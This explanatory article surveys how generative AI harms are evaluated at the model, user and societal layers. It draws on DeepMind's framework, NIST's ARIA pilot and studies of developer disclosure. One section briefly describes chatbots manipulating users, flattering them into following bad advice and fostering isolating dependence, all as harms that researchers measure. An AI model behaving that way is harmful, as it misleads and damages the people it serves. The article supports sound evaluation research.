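# Evaluating generative AI at three layers: the model, its users and society

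## What are the three layers of evaluation?

Generative AI systems are programs that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Most of the safety tests that developers run examine the program by itself, by sending it a request and scoring the reply. In October 2023, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a wider scheme with three layers: what a system can do, how it affects the people who use it, and how it affects society, the economy and the natural environment. The word "sociotechnical" refers to the idea that people and machines together make a technology work, so studying the machine covers only part of it.

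### Models, systems and products

A model is the trained core of a generative AI system. In a chatbot, it is a very large set of numbers, which the developer adjusts by running the model on huge quantities of text until it predicts text well. Few people use a bare model. The developer usually fine-tunes it, which means training it further on selected examples or on people's ratings of its answers, and often adds filters that block certain requests or replies. Weidinger and colleagues call the base model with its fine-tuning and filters an "AI system", which is ready for someone to build into a product. The public uses the product, which has an interface, a purpose and an audience.

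The same system can be used in very different products. Weidinger and colleagues compare a news application with a tool for creative work. A false statement is likely to matter more in the news application, where readers may take the text as fact. A tester can run the same accuracy test on both, but an error rate that is tolerable in the creative tool may be far too high for the news application.

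An evaluation, in their definition, measures how a system performs or what effects it has. Some evaluations are exploratory, such as open-ended probing. In a directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a target, such as a risk of harm, defines it in observable terms, measures it, and judges the result against some standard of what is good, fair or safe enough. That last step is a value judgement, and so is the choice of target, since somebody has to decide which harms deserve measuring.

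A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs, so anyone can compare different models on the same test. Two well-known benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, began as tests of how language software works out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly use them to assess "bias", because they show how strongly a model ties occupations to one gender. A model could do well on both and still be biased against people because of their age or religion.

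Developers publish such results in a system card, a document describing the tests they ran on a model at release.

### What each layer examines

Evaluators at the capability layer look at the system and its technical parts. They can count how often it states falsehoods, check whether it gets worse in other languages, or search the training data for private information. They can also test the filters, which sometimes remove too much material about particular groups, and measure the energy the system uses for each reply. None of these tests requires members of the public to take part. For misinformation, the example Weidinger and colleagues use throughout, a capability test can indicate how likely the system is to produce false output.

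At the human interaction layer, evaluators study the people who use the system or see what it produces, and ask whether the false output deceives them. The answer depends on who is reading, what they want from the system, and whether the product clearly labels synthetic content. Evaluators also ask whether the system does its job for different groups of users, and whether using it has side effects, such as overreliance. Some of these effects show only after weeks or months of use. Weidinger and colleagues also include the workers who label data for AI companies and see harmful outputs on the job.

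Evaluation at the systemic layer examines the larger system that the technology enters. Misinformation, for example, may reduce people's trust in shared media, depending on how a society passes information around and whether it has institutions that check facts. Some effects appear only at scale. If millions of people draw on the same few models, their writing and ideas may grow more alike, although nothing looks wrong in any single conversation. Other effects are too small to detect in one user but add up across a population. The system can also be a single clinic or school. Evaluators might study how a tool changes the care that the clinic provides, or which uses of a chatbot count as cheating in the school.

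Each layer adds context to the one inside it, and the boundaries between layers are blurred. In a plain-language summary, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) describe the layers as "a matter of degree" and place 85.6 percent of the existing evaluations they had gathered at the capability layer. Adversarial testing, in which a tester tries to make the system misbehave, can belong to more than one layer. If the tester succeeds, the test reveals a capability. If the evaluator also records how much trouble the tester had, the test provides evidence about human interaction by indicating how hard it would be for a malicious user to get what they want. Outer layers also influence inner ones, because society shapes the opinions of the people who rate a model's answers, and those ratings shape the model.

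Weidinger and colleagues say that no layer is more important than the others. A capability test can give early warning of harm but cannot establish that harm follows, and a study of users gives little insight into effects at scale, so neither can replace the other layers. They also say that the layers do not form a sequence. Evaluators can start work at all three before a product exists by inspecting the training data, studying how people come to believe false claims, and examining how comparable technologies affected the economy.

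Weidinger and colleagues concede that the layers roughly track the life of a system, from basic capabilities through user testing to wide deployment. They also accept that a system's direct effects on society may stay unknown until after release. Evaluators can work at different layers in parallel, but the quality of their evidence will differ. Before release, an evaluator at the capability layer can already test the actual system, while one at the systemic layer has to work with forecasts and analogies.

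### Where the idea comes from

The framework takes its central idea from safety engineering, particularly Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book about accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and other complex technology. Engineers traditionally made such technology safe one component at a time. They worked out how each component might fail, then made it more reliable or added a backup. Leveson argues that this worked well for fairly simple electromechanical machines but does not work for systems full of software and people.

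Her clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. As its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they gave off spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as evidence that the craft had landed, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had failed to account for how they would interact.

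Leveson explains why analysing a system part by part misses this sort of accident. The method makes sense only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops between the parts, and their interactions are simple. These assumptions hold for many physical structures but fail where people are involved, because people respond to the machine, to each other and to the pressure of a timetable.

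The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing 193 people, after it sailed with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The first officer had left the deck early to keep to schedule, and the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. The open car deck, designed for drivers' convenience, let the water run to one side as the ship turned. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and drew up the timetable each made reasonable decisions given the information they had. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident.

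Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be judged from its parts alone. For example, nobody can tell whether a valve is safe without knowing the plant around it. Safety also differs from reliability. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it in the mall is far less safe. Weidinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that a model's safety depends on its users and their society.

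The analogy is good but imperfect in two ways. A valve has a specification, whereas developers offer many generative models for almost any purpose, so there is no settled list of uses to test against. This strengthens the case against component testing. However, Leveson writes about accidents, which she defines as events that bring an unplanned and unacceptable loss. After a crash, investigators know that something went wrong and can work backwards. A slow decline of trust in the news has no single event to work back from, and it has many possible causes besides AI. Her argument is a reason to study the whole system, but her methods are harder to apply to harms of this kind.

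### A division into two levels

Four months before the DeepMind proposal, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) had divided evaluation differently, into two levels, in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*. They developed their guide through workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. The first level covers tests of the "base system", meaning a model and its components, including training data, without a particular application in mind. It has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental impact, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content. The second level, "people and society", has five broad categories, ranging from trustworthiness and autonomy to the concentration of authority.

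The two schemes agree about much of the ground, but they sort several harms differently.

| What an evaluator might study | Solaiman and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes in outputs | Base system | Capability |
| Working conditions of data labellers | Base system | Human interaction |
| Energy that the system uses | Base system | Capability, as an early sign of environmental harm |
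| Users' overreliance on outputs | People and society | Human interaction |
| Public trust in media | People and society | Systemic |
| Effects on jobs | People and society | Systemic |

Solaiman and colleagues classify evaluations by whether the evaluator needs to know how people will use the system. Data labellers do their work whatever the final product is, so they belong with the base system. Weidinger and colleagues classify evaluations by who or what is being studied, so they group labellers with users, because labellers are people exposed to the system's outputs.

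The two-level scheme helps evaluators consider the costs of building a system from the start, which they could easily forget if they thought only about users. But it groups overreliance with trust in media, although they need different evidence. An experiment with volunteers can show that people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, but not that a country has stopped believing its newspapers. Three layers are therefore better for asking how far a model test can predict harm to a person, and how far it can predict harm to a society.

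Later researchers have used both schemes. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) discusses them together, then turns to context, examining what makes a society more or less resilient to the risks of AI. If context helps determine whether harm occurs, it is worth measuring too. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a project that tests how models affect people, still uses the split between capability, human interaction and wider effects.

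### The claim to test

The three layers rest on the claim that context decides whether a capability causes harm, so tests of the model alone will miss some harms. Weidinger and colleagues argue that people suffer harm outside the test, so a test score is only a proxy for that harm. They add that some risks arise only when a system, its users and their institutions interact, so nobody could find them by inspecting the system alone.

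Leveson holds that nobody can assess the safety of a component in isolation, but Weidinger and colleagues treat capability tests as useful early indicators. Solaiman and colleagues argue that tests without context give only narrow insights but can still reveal patterns that would be unacceptable in any context. This exception seems right, since no study of users is needed to condemn a system that readily produces sexual images of children. The claim that safety can't be assessed without context is most plausible for harms that depend on people's beliefs or habits, such as those from misinformation.

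One way to check it is to hold the system fixed and change the setting. The test score stays the same, so if the harm rises or falls with a different group of users or a different product, context affects the harm. A more demanding check is to compare several models and see whether those with better scores also do less harm in use. If the two rankings agreed across many settings, a cheap model test could replace an expensive user study, and the upper layers would add little. Evaluators would have to name the settings in advance, though, because otherwise a defender of the framework could explain away any result by pointing to an unmeasured feature of the context.

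Model tests can also raise false alarms. A system that often gets facts wrong may mislead nobody if its users check everything. The claim, however, is only that tests miss some harms, so a single clear case would prove it. A developer also needs to know how many harms the tests miss, how serious they are, and whether a study of users or of society would have caught them in time.

Some evidence comes from the related question of whether AI systems are useful. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law where impressive benchmark results did not translate into practical value. These cases suggest that a system can score well without producing good outcomes in use. Because they are all disappointments, they cannot show how common the problem is, and a tool that is useless is not necessarily harmful.

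## How is a harm measured at each layer?

Misinformation and bias are what social scientists call constructs, ideas that cannot be observed directly and have to be studied through things that can. Psychologists, for example, study anxiety through answers to a questionnaire. AI evaluators also have to choose something observable to measure, and that choice largely determines what their results mean.

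### From a broad harm to a measurement

A directed evaluation has four steps: choose a harm, operationalise it, measure it and judge the result. Operationalising a harm means picking something observable to stand for it. An evaluator who wants to measure bias in an image generator could ask for a hundred pictures of nurses and count how many show women. The count is easy to make and repeat, but it covers only one occupation and one kind of bias.

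Weidinger and colleagues propose defining a separate measure of each harm at every layer, because each layer reveals different parts of it. For dangerous information, an evaluator at the capability layer can test whether the system gives out harmful biological knowledge. At the human interaction layer, the evaluator can study how likely people are to make a dangerous compound by accident when they use the system as a laboratory assistant, or how hard it is for a malicious user to get usable help. At the systemic layer, the evaluator can model how someone might distribute a biohazard made with such help.

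Measuring harm involves value judgements at every step. A test of a safety filter may have to combine harmful replies let through and harmless replies blocked into one score, so someone must decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer. The final judgement also needs a standard of comparison. Suppose a chatbot gives false answers to 4 percent of medical questions. That might be better than a search engine and worse than a nurse, and which comparison matters can't be determined from the error rate alone.

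### When a test measures the wrong thing

Construct validity is how far a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) looked for failures of validity in stereotyping benchmarks and found that many lacked a clear account of what they measured. One test measured harmful stereotyping by the association between pairs of words, but only some of the pairs were harmful. Weidinger and colleagues report that one of the harmless pairs was "Norwegian" and "salmon".

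Harmless items, such as the pairing of Norwegians with salmon, can reverse a result. Suppose a benchmark has 100 word pairs, of which 70 express harmful stereotypes and 30 are harmless. One model associates the words in 10 of the harmful pairs and all 30 harmless ones, so it scores 40. Another associates the words in 35 of the harmful pairs and none of the harmless ones, so it scores 35. The second model looks less biased, although it reproduces more than three times as many harmful stereotypes. The first model's developer could lower its score just by training it to drop harmless associations.

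A test can also be too narrow, or its results may hold only under the conditions in which the evaluator ran it. A study's ecological validity is how closely those conditions resemble ordinary use. A laboratory quiz about news headlines may measure exactly what it is meant to and still predict little about how people read the news on a phone.

Weidinger and colleagues recommend starting from existing research on the harm, inviting experts and people with different perspectives to challenge the definition, and writing down what the chosen measure leaves out. They also recommend comparing several measures of the same harm. Models sometimes do well on one benchmark and badly on another that supposedly tests the same thing, which suggests that at least one of them measures something else. Combining many tests into a single score makes these disagreements harder to see.

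### Misinformation at three layers

For misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues first name narrower concepts that make up the harm, then look for ways to measure each one.

Factuality is the obvious concept to measure at the capability layer. An evaluator can check a system's statements against a collection of accepted facts, such as Wikipedia, or ask annotators whether they can trace each statement to a source. The score is the share of statements that are supported. But a statement may match an unreliable source. People may also disagree about the right answer to a political question, and in a new epidemic the accepted answer can change within months, leaving the test out of date. Pictures and videos are harder to check because evaluators have few large, current databases to compare them with.

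Weidinger and colleagues suggest measuring how convincing an output looks as well as whether it is false, because some falsehoods are harmless, such as a video of a cat scuba diving that few people would believe. Automated scores do this for generated pictures by comparing them with real ones, but critics have found that some of these scores correlate poorly with what people see. Societal relevance matters too, since a fake video of police brutality may do more damage shortly before an election. To measure relevance, Weidinger and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers and journalists draw up criteria, such as whether an output concerns law or medicine and how much fear or anger it evokes.

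At the human interaction layer, evaluators measure what people come to believe. They can show volunteers a mix of true and false items and record which ones they believe. Several studies reviewed by Weidinger and colleagues found that AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. To measure persuasion, evaluators can ask people their opinions on a policy, have them read an AI-written argument, and ask again.

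People may also stop believing things that are true. Someone who knows that fakes are common may dismiss a genuine video of a crime. Putting warning labels on some fakes may also make unlabelled content seem more accurate. An evaluator who measured only whether people rejected the labelled fakes would miss that effect.

At the systemic layer, evaluators measure harm across whole populations. They can track public trust in the media as people take up AI systems, or measure how much synthetic content is in circulation. Weidinger and colleagues point to Allen and colleagues (2020), who estimated the prevalence of fake news in the United States from nationally representative samples of what people consumed on phones, computers and television. Evaluators could estimate the prevalence of synthetic content in the same way. Weidinger and colleagues also cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023),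 who examined whether people contribute less to the open web once they can ask an AI system. The study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system.

Weidinger and colleagues also put tests of watermarks, hidden signals that identify content as AI-made, at the systemic layer. This is odd because an engineer can test whether a watermark survives cropping with only a file and a detector, and the test does not measure how much synthetic content people encounter.

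The case study's results are in several units: the share of statements that are false, the share of readers deceived, and the change in national trust. It has no formula for converting one into another.

### Methods and their weaknesses

Weidinger and colleagues group the available methods by layer. The table gives the main weakness of each.

| Layer | Method | What evaluators do | Main weakness |
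|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human annotation | Have people rate outputs against set criteria | Ratings depend on who the annotators are, and they seldom represent the public |
| Capability | Benchmarking | Score outputs on a fixed set of tasks | The tasks often cover less than the benchmark's name implies |
| Capability | Adversarial testing | Try to make the system misbehave | Testers find only what they have the skill and imagination to look for |
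| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments | Study volunteers under controlled conditions | The setting is artificial, and small samples miss small effects |
| Human interaction | User research | Observe, survey or interview people using a particular product | Findings often do not extend to other products |
| Human interaction | Passive monitoring | Observe ordinary use without intervening | It rarely shows what caused an effect |
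| Systemic | Staged release and pilot studies | Introduce the system to a limited group or institution | Effects in a small trial may disappear once use is widespread |
| Systemic | Impact assessments | Track social or economic indicators, or question those affected | Evidence gathered after release comes too late to prevent the harm |
| Systemic | Forecasts and simulations | Project effects from capabilities or similar technologies | Results depend heavily on uncertain assumptions |

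Researchers often have to choose between control and realism. In an experiment, they can show a warning label to one group and not to another, and so be fairly confident about what the label did. But the volunteers know they are in a study. Researchers who monitor a real service see people behaving normally, but the people who rely on the service most may differ from other users in many ways. Using both methods helps because monitoring can reveal a pattern that researchers can then test in an experiment.

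Monitoring can also detect effects that outlast the conversation. Researchers found that players of the board game Go changed in skill and style after they practised on a platform with an AI teacher. A test of the teacher's own moves would have missed these changes.

At the systemic layer, effects measured in a small group may not hold once a technology is widely adopted. A firm that gives a writing assistant to half its staff may find that they produce more than their colleagues, but the firm may gain no advantage if every competitor buys the same assistant. Economists making forecasts can estimate how many of a worker's tasks an AI system could perform, but they cannot tell from that figure whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job.

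### Harms that build up over a conversation

Most of these methods can cover either a single reply or months of use, but evaluators have mostly studied single replies. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024; since revised) argues that studying single replies misses interaction harms, which develop through repeated exchanges. Its examples include manipulation, overreliance and inappropriate relationships with chatbots.

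Such a harm can be compositional, meaning that each reply looks acceptable but the pattern does damage. It is kind for a companion chatbot to tell a lonely user once that it is always available, but saying so every evening while the user stops answering friends' messages may deepen the isolation. The behaviour can also be emergent, appearing only after several turns. A 2025 study led by Ibrahim found that chatbots' expressions of selfhood, emotion or relationship appeared disproportionately later in a conversation.

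These two problems need different remedies. A longer test conversation can expose emergent behaviour even if the evaluator scores each reply separately. With a compositional harm, every reply would pass when scored separately, however long the conversation ran, so the evaluator has to score the conversation as a whole.

Existing tests also tend to assume a single "universal" user. Researchers write a fixed set of prompts and assume everyone would get the same answers. But models respond to clues about the user, and an average score can hide the resulting differences. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which models changed how often they refused dangerous requests depending on the user's apparent identity, and responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English. A user's distress, or habit of treating the chatbot as a friend, may also change the replies.

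Ibrahim and colleagues also object that a model's outputs alone don't show their impact on users. An evaluator can label a reply manipulative by reading it, but has to study the user to learn whether the manipulation worked. Similarly, a friendly tone is not evidence that anyone has become dependent on the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues still see a use for tests of outputs alone, but such a test is valid only if experiments with people have linked the behaviour it measures to an effect. Evaluators can then test new models for that behaviour cheaply.

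One of their three principles for designing better evaluations is to build scenarios around what users want and how they work with the system. A user may intend to hurt someone, may be harmed themselves, or may hurt others by accident, for instance by trusting a biased model's view of a job applicant. Some users hand over a whole task, some ask for suggestions on their own work, and others just chat, so a scenario that suits one of these uses may be useless for another.

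Another principle is to specify the causal link between the model's behaviour and its effect on a person. This tells the evaluator what to vary and what to measure. Someone who suspects that flattery makes people follow bad advice could vary the amount of flattery and count how often people take the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring people's attitudes and feelings, their actions during and after the conversation, and the quality of what they produce with the model's help. Questionnaires can cover feelings, and behaviour, such as whether people donate money when the AI recommends it, provides a separate check.

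The remaining principle is to choose the form of human participation that suits the study. Logs of real conversations are realistic and numerous enough to contain rare events, but companies often keep them private, and logs alone seldom establish causes. Controlled studies can, but they are expensive and take place in artificial conditions. Researchers can use simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person, to explore situations that would be unethical to try on a vulnerable volunteer. However, simulated users may be unrealistic or reduce minority groups to caricatures.

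### Do simulated users count?

Weidinger and colleagues state that evaluation at the human interaction layer "always requires human participants", because it studies effects on people. In a footnote, they describe simulating participants as too immature a method to support responsible decisions about AI development. But Ibrahim and colleagues count an automated test as interactive if the simulated user adapts realistically and the test captures how the conversation develops. They count a study as static, even with human volunteers, if each volunteer judges a single reply.

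Part of this disagreement is about words. Weidinger and colleagues classify an evaluation by what it studies, while Ibrahim and colleagues classify it by whether it follows an exchange over time or measures the effect on the user. A simulated user can help show that a chatbot becomes more flattering after twenty turns, which is a fact about the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves insist that only measurements of people can show whether the flattery harms anyone. It therefore makes sense to treat a test with simulated users as a long capability test, unless researchers have shown that its results match effects on real people.

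The two camps also overlap. Weidinger co-authored the 2025 study of humanlike behaviour in chatbots, which used simulated users and then an experiment with people to validate the results. How closely simulated users match real ones remains an empirical question.

### NIST's pilot of three kinds of test

The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining tests of models with tests involving people. The programme aims to improve assessments of risk and impact, according to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, ARIA 0.1, for which five organisations submitted seven applications.

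The pilot had three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect a person's dietary needs and preferences, and in Pathfinder it had to give accurate travel information. Each scenario had guardrails, or rules about what the application may reveal and what it must withhold. An application could break them by revealing too much, such as a plot twist, or by withholding too much, such as the names of other shows an actor had appeared in.

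NIST ran three kinds of test. In model testing, an engineer sent the application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its guardrails, then reported how many attacks worked and how much effort the attacks took. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip or a meal, until they felt they had the information they needed. They then rated its helpfulness, accuracy and other qualities, and said how likely they were to take the trip or cook the meal.

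Annotators judged the conversations separately. NIST (2025) counts 508 annotated dialogues and 1,582 annotations by seven people. The annotators could not always reach a clear judgement, even about recipes and television plots. In the uncalibrated answers about whether an application had broken a guardrail, they chose "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not determine the answer 111 times.

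*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) converts every annotation and questionnaire answer to a common scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. In the pilot, this is the risk that an application is not "valid and reliable", roughly that it fails to do its job properly. The published example covers three pairings of an application with a task.

| Risk score (0 to 10) | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
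|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing: annotators only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: users | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Red teaming: mean** | **2.88** | **3.55** | **3.39** |
| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Field testing: mean** | **2.36** | **4.29** | **2.80** |
| **Overall: highest of the three tests** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

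For application A, the annotators' score for red teaming was 3.52 and the red teamers' own answers came to 2.24, so the red teaming score is the mean, 2.88. Field testing is scored the same way. Model testing has only an annotator score because nobody used the application. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores, which for A is the 2.88 from red teaming.

NIST warns that comparisons between columns are not meaningful, because each column combines a different application with a different task. The table therefore cannot show that C is riskier than A. Comparing scores within a column is more useful. Model testing produced the lowest score for A and B but the highest for C, so in this small example the scripted test was not consistently too low or too high.

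However, the tests did not all use the same questions. Annotators rated superfluous information in red teaming and field testing but not in model testing. That item barely distinguished the three applications, which scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing and all scored 4.69 in red teaming. Averaging only the five annotation items that all the tests share gives field-testing scores of 2.13 for A, 2.88 for B and 2.84 for C. Model-testing scores are still lower than field-testing scores for A and B, and higher for C.

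The rules for combining scores also affect the result. For field testers' answers, Greenberg and colleagues used the median, the middle value when the scores are put in order. Application B scored 5.00, the midpoint of the scale, on each of unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction, 1.67 on inaccuracy and 0 on revealing spoilers. The median of these scores is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. Using the mean would lower B's field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46 and its overall score to 3.55, the score from red teaming.

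Taking the highest score as the overall result is cautious, since a good result in one test cannot cancel a bad result in another. But the overall result can then depend on the weakest evidence. Application C's 6.30 came from model testing, where, as Greenberg and colleagues point out, the high scores were based on small samples. They suggest that field testers may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may struggle with automated single prompts, or that the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The last explanation is easy to believe, because all eight prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one specified "the more raw, the better".

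The user ratings came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the scores have no estimate of uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use the scores to describe the applications but not to rank them. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. NIST has continued with the approach and in September 2026 published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

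Construct validity is a larger problem than sample size, because the tasks were harmless substitutes for the risks NIST had in mind. Television spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, meal planning for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and travel planning for confident falsehoods. The substitutes spare testers from handling dangerous material, but someone would have to show that the results carry over to the real risks. A model might refuse to reveal the ending of a series and still explain how to make a poison, because its developers trained it differently on the two subjects.

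The pilot's field testing covered the human interaction layer, but only in brief sessions, which would miss most of the slowly developing harms that concern Ibrahim and colleagues. The pilot did not evaluate the systemic layer, so it could not have detected effects that appear only when millions of people use the same travel planner.

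## How much evaluation reaches beyond the model?

NIST had people use the applications it tested, which few evaluations do. According to Weidinger and Isaac, 85.6 percent of the safety evaluations they had gathered by 2023 were at the capability layer, 9.1 percent at the human interaction layer and 5.3 percent at the systemic layer.

### The 2023 count

Weidinger and colleagues built the list from every evaluation they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. They accepted academic papers and online reports that presented an evaluation and its results for a generative AI system. The evaluation could be a dataset with a scoring rule or a method such as a user study. They labelled each entry by the kind of output it tested, the harm it addressed and its layer.

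Every entry counts once, so a benchmark with a few hundred prompts counts as much as a long study of a hospital. The percentages also don't show how often anyone runs each test. A bias benchmark that every developer runs on every new model still adds only one to the total. Capability tests may therefore have made up more than 85.6 percent of the testing developers did.

The count is also a poor guide to which methods exist. Researchers measured public trust in the media long before chatbots, but their methods were counted only if someone had already applied them to generative AI.

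Coverage was also uneven within the capability layer. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms (stereotyped, distorted or abusive portrayals of groups). Fourteen dealt with gender and occupation, while age, religion and social class got little attention. Three-quarters of all the evaluations tested only text, four tested audio and none tested video. Weidinger and colleagues suspect that capability tests dominate partly because of company announcements, since the big launches of the time mostly disclosed tests of that kind.

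A list based on what a group of researchers already knows can reflect their own interests. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeated the exercise with a systematic search. They searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and the system cards of major models, followed citations, and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and again most examined a model's outputs in isolation. The search covered only publications in English.

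Both reviews stop in 2023, before much of the research on chatbot users appeared, so neither shows the current balance. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, still call the evaluation of these systems insufficient. This is the expert judgement of a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities, and it doesn't update the count.

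### What developers disclose

The more recent *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models. The study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

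Reuel and colleagues used the seven "base system" categories, from bias to the labour of data workers, in Solaiman and colleagues' two-level scheme. They deliberately left out effects on people and society, so despite its title, the study does not measure the upper two layers. Only the labour category would belong to the human interaction layer in the DeepMind scheme. The study shows how much developers disclose about matters they can mostly assess without users.

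Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on each category:

- 0: the report does not mention an evaluation.
- 1: it mentions the subject vaguely, for example by stating that the developer checks for bias.
- 2: it gives a concrete result but little about the method.
- 3: it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context.

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. The gap comes partly from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for third-party evaluations of each category, so a paper on bias was included because it reported something about bias. A developer's report was included because the developer had released a model, and it scored 0 on any category it didn't cover. A statistical analysis found a gap in all seven categories, but it could not remove this difference in sampling.

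The 0.77 figure also seems to include material that developers published after release. The study's quarterly averages for release reports, weighted by the number of models, come to about 0.56, which is closer to what a buyer or regulator would have had on the day of release.

A high score means a report is detailed, so a badly designed benchmark could still earn a 3 if it is fully described. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nobody can judge an evaluation's quality until the developer discloses enough about it.

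They also found that reporting had declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. Combining their quarterly averages by year gives these scores for release reports:

| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

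"Sensitive content" covers material such as hate speech and violence. Environmental reporting fell furthest. Some of the drop in 2023 may reflect new developers entering the sample, since the number of models more than doubled that year. However, Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared each developer with its own earlier releases, which avoids this problem. Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. The bias scores are erratic, though. They rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025, and the later score is based on only 11 models.

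Developers reported least about the people who label data and moderate content. Only 15 of the 186 release reports mentioned their work at all.

### Why developers report so little

To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said that companies report nothing about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". An interviewee said of bias that "it's something we downplay", and blamed the political climate.

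Sensitive content gets more attention because a hateful reply can embarrass the company. One interviewee added that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most other social impacts.

Some of the obstacles are practical. Interviewees described a shortage of good methods and of staff to run evaluations. The emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on where the data centre is, and some firms that rent out computing power won't give a developer even the zip code.

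Reuel and colleagues distinguish between subjects that are hard to evaluate and subjects that developers have chosen to neglect. Even a willing developer would struggle to evaluate privacy and labour, because reliable methods are lacking. Developers used to report environmental impact and then stopped, so a lack of will is the likelier explanation for that gap, although ten anonymous interviews cannot show how common each reason is.

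Missing disclosures about a model also limit evaluation of its effects on society. Outsiders can test a model for bias as long as they can send it prompts, but they can't observe how much computing went into training it or how many people labelled its data. To estimate AI's effect on a region's water or electricity supply, researchers need figures that only the developer and its suppliers have.

### How OpenAI tests for emotional reliance

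A month after those interviews, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance, a harm from the human interaction layer, to its baseline safety tests for future models. It would also add mental health emergencies other than suicide, having already tested for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI committed to running these tests, but the announcement did not include a score that would stop a release.

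OpenAI describes emotional reliance as a pattern in which someone shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies in such conversations and consulted clinicians about it. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. If a user says they would rather talk to an AI than to people, the model should be warm but encourage them to keep up their human relationships.

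The company then updated GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and measured the change in three ways.

| Measure | Result for emotional reliance | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Replies that followed the guide rose from 50 to 97 percent | GPT-5 as of August 2025 |
| Estimate from ordinary ChatGPT traffic | About 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the guide | GPT-5 as of August 2025 |
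| Clinicians' ratings (sample of 507) | 42 percent fewer undesired replies | GPT-4o, an older model |

On the automated test, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 50 to 3 percent, a reduction of 94 percent. OpenAI estimated a smaller reduction in ordinary traffic, perhaps because the test used conversations chosen to make models fail. The clinicians' figure is much smaller, but it comes from a comparison with a different model, so these numbers can't be used to tell whether clinicians judged replies more strictly than the software did.

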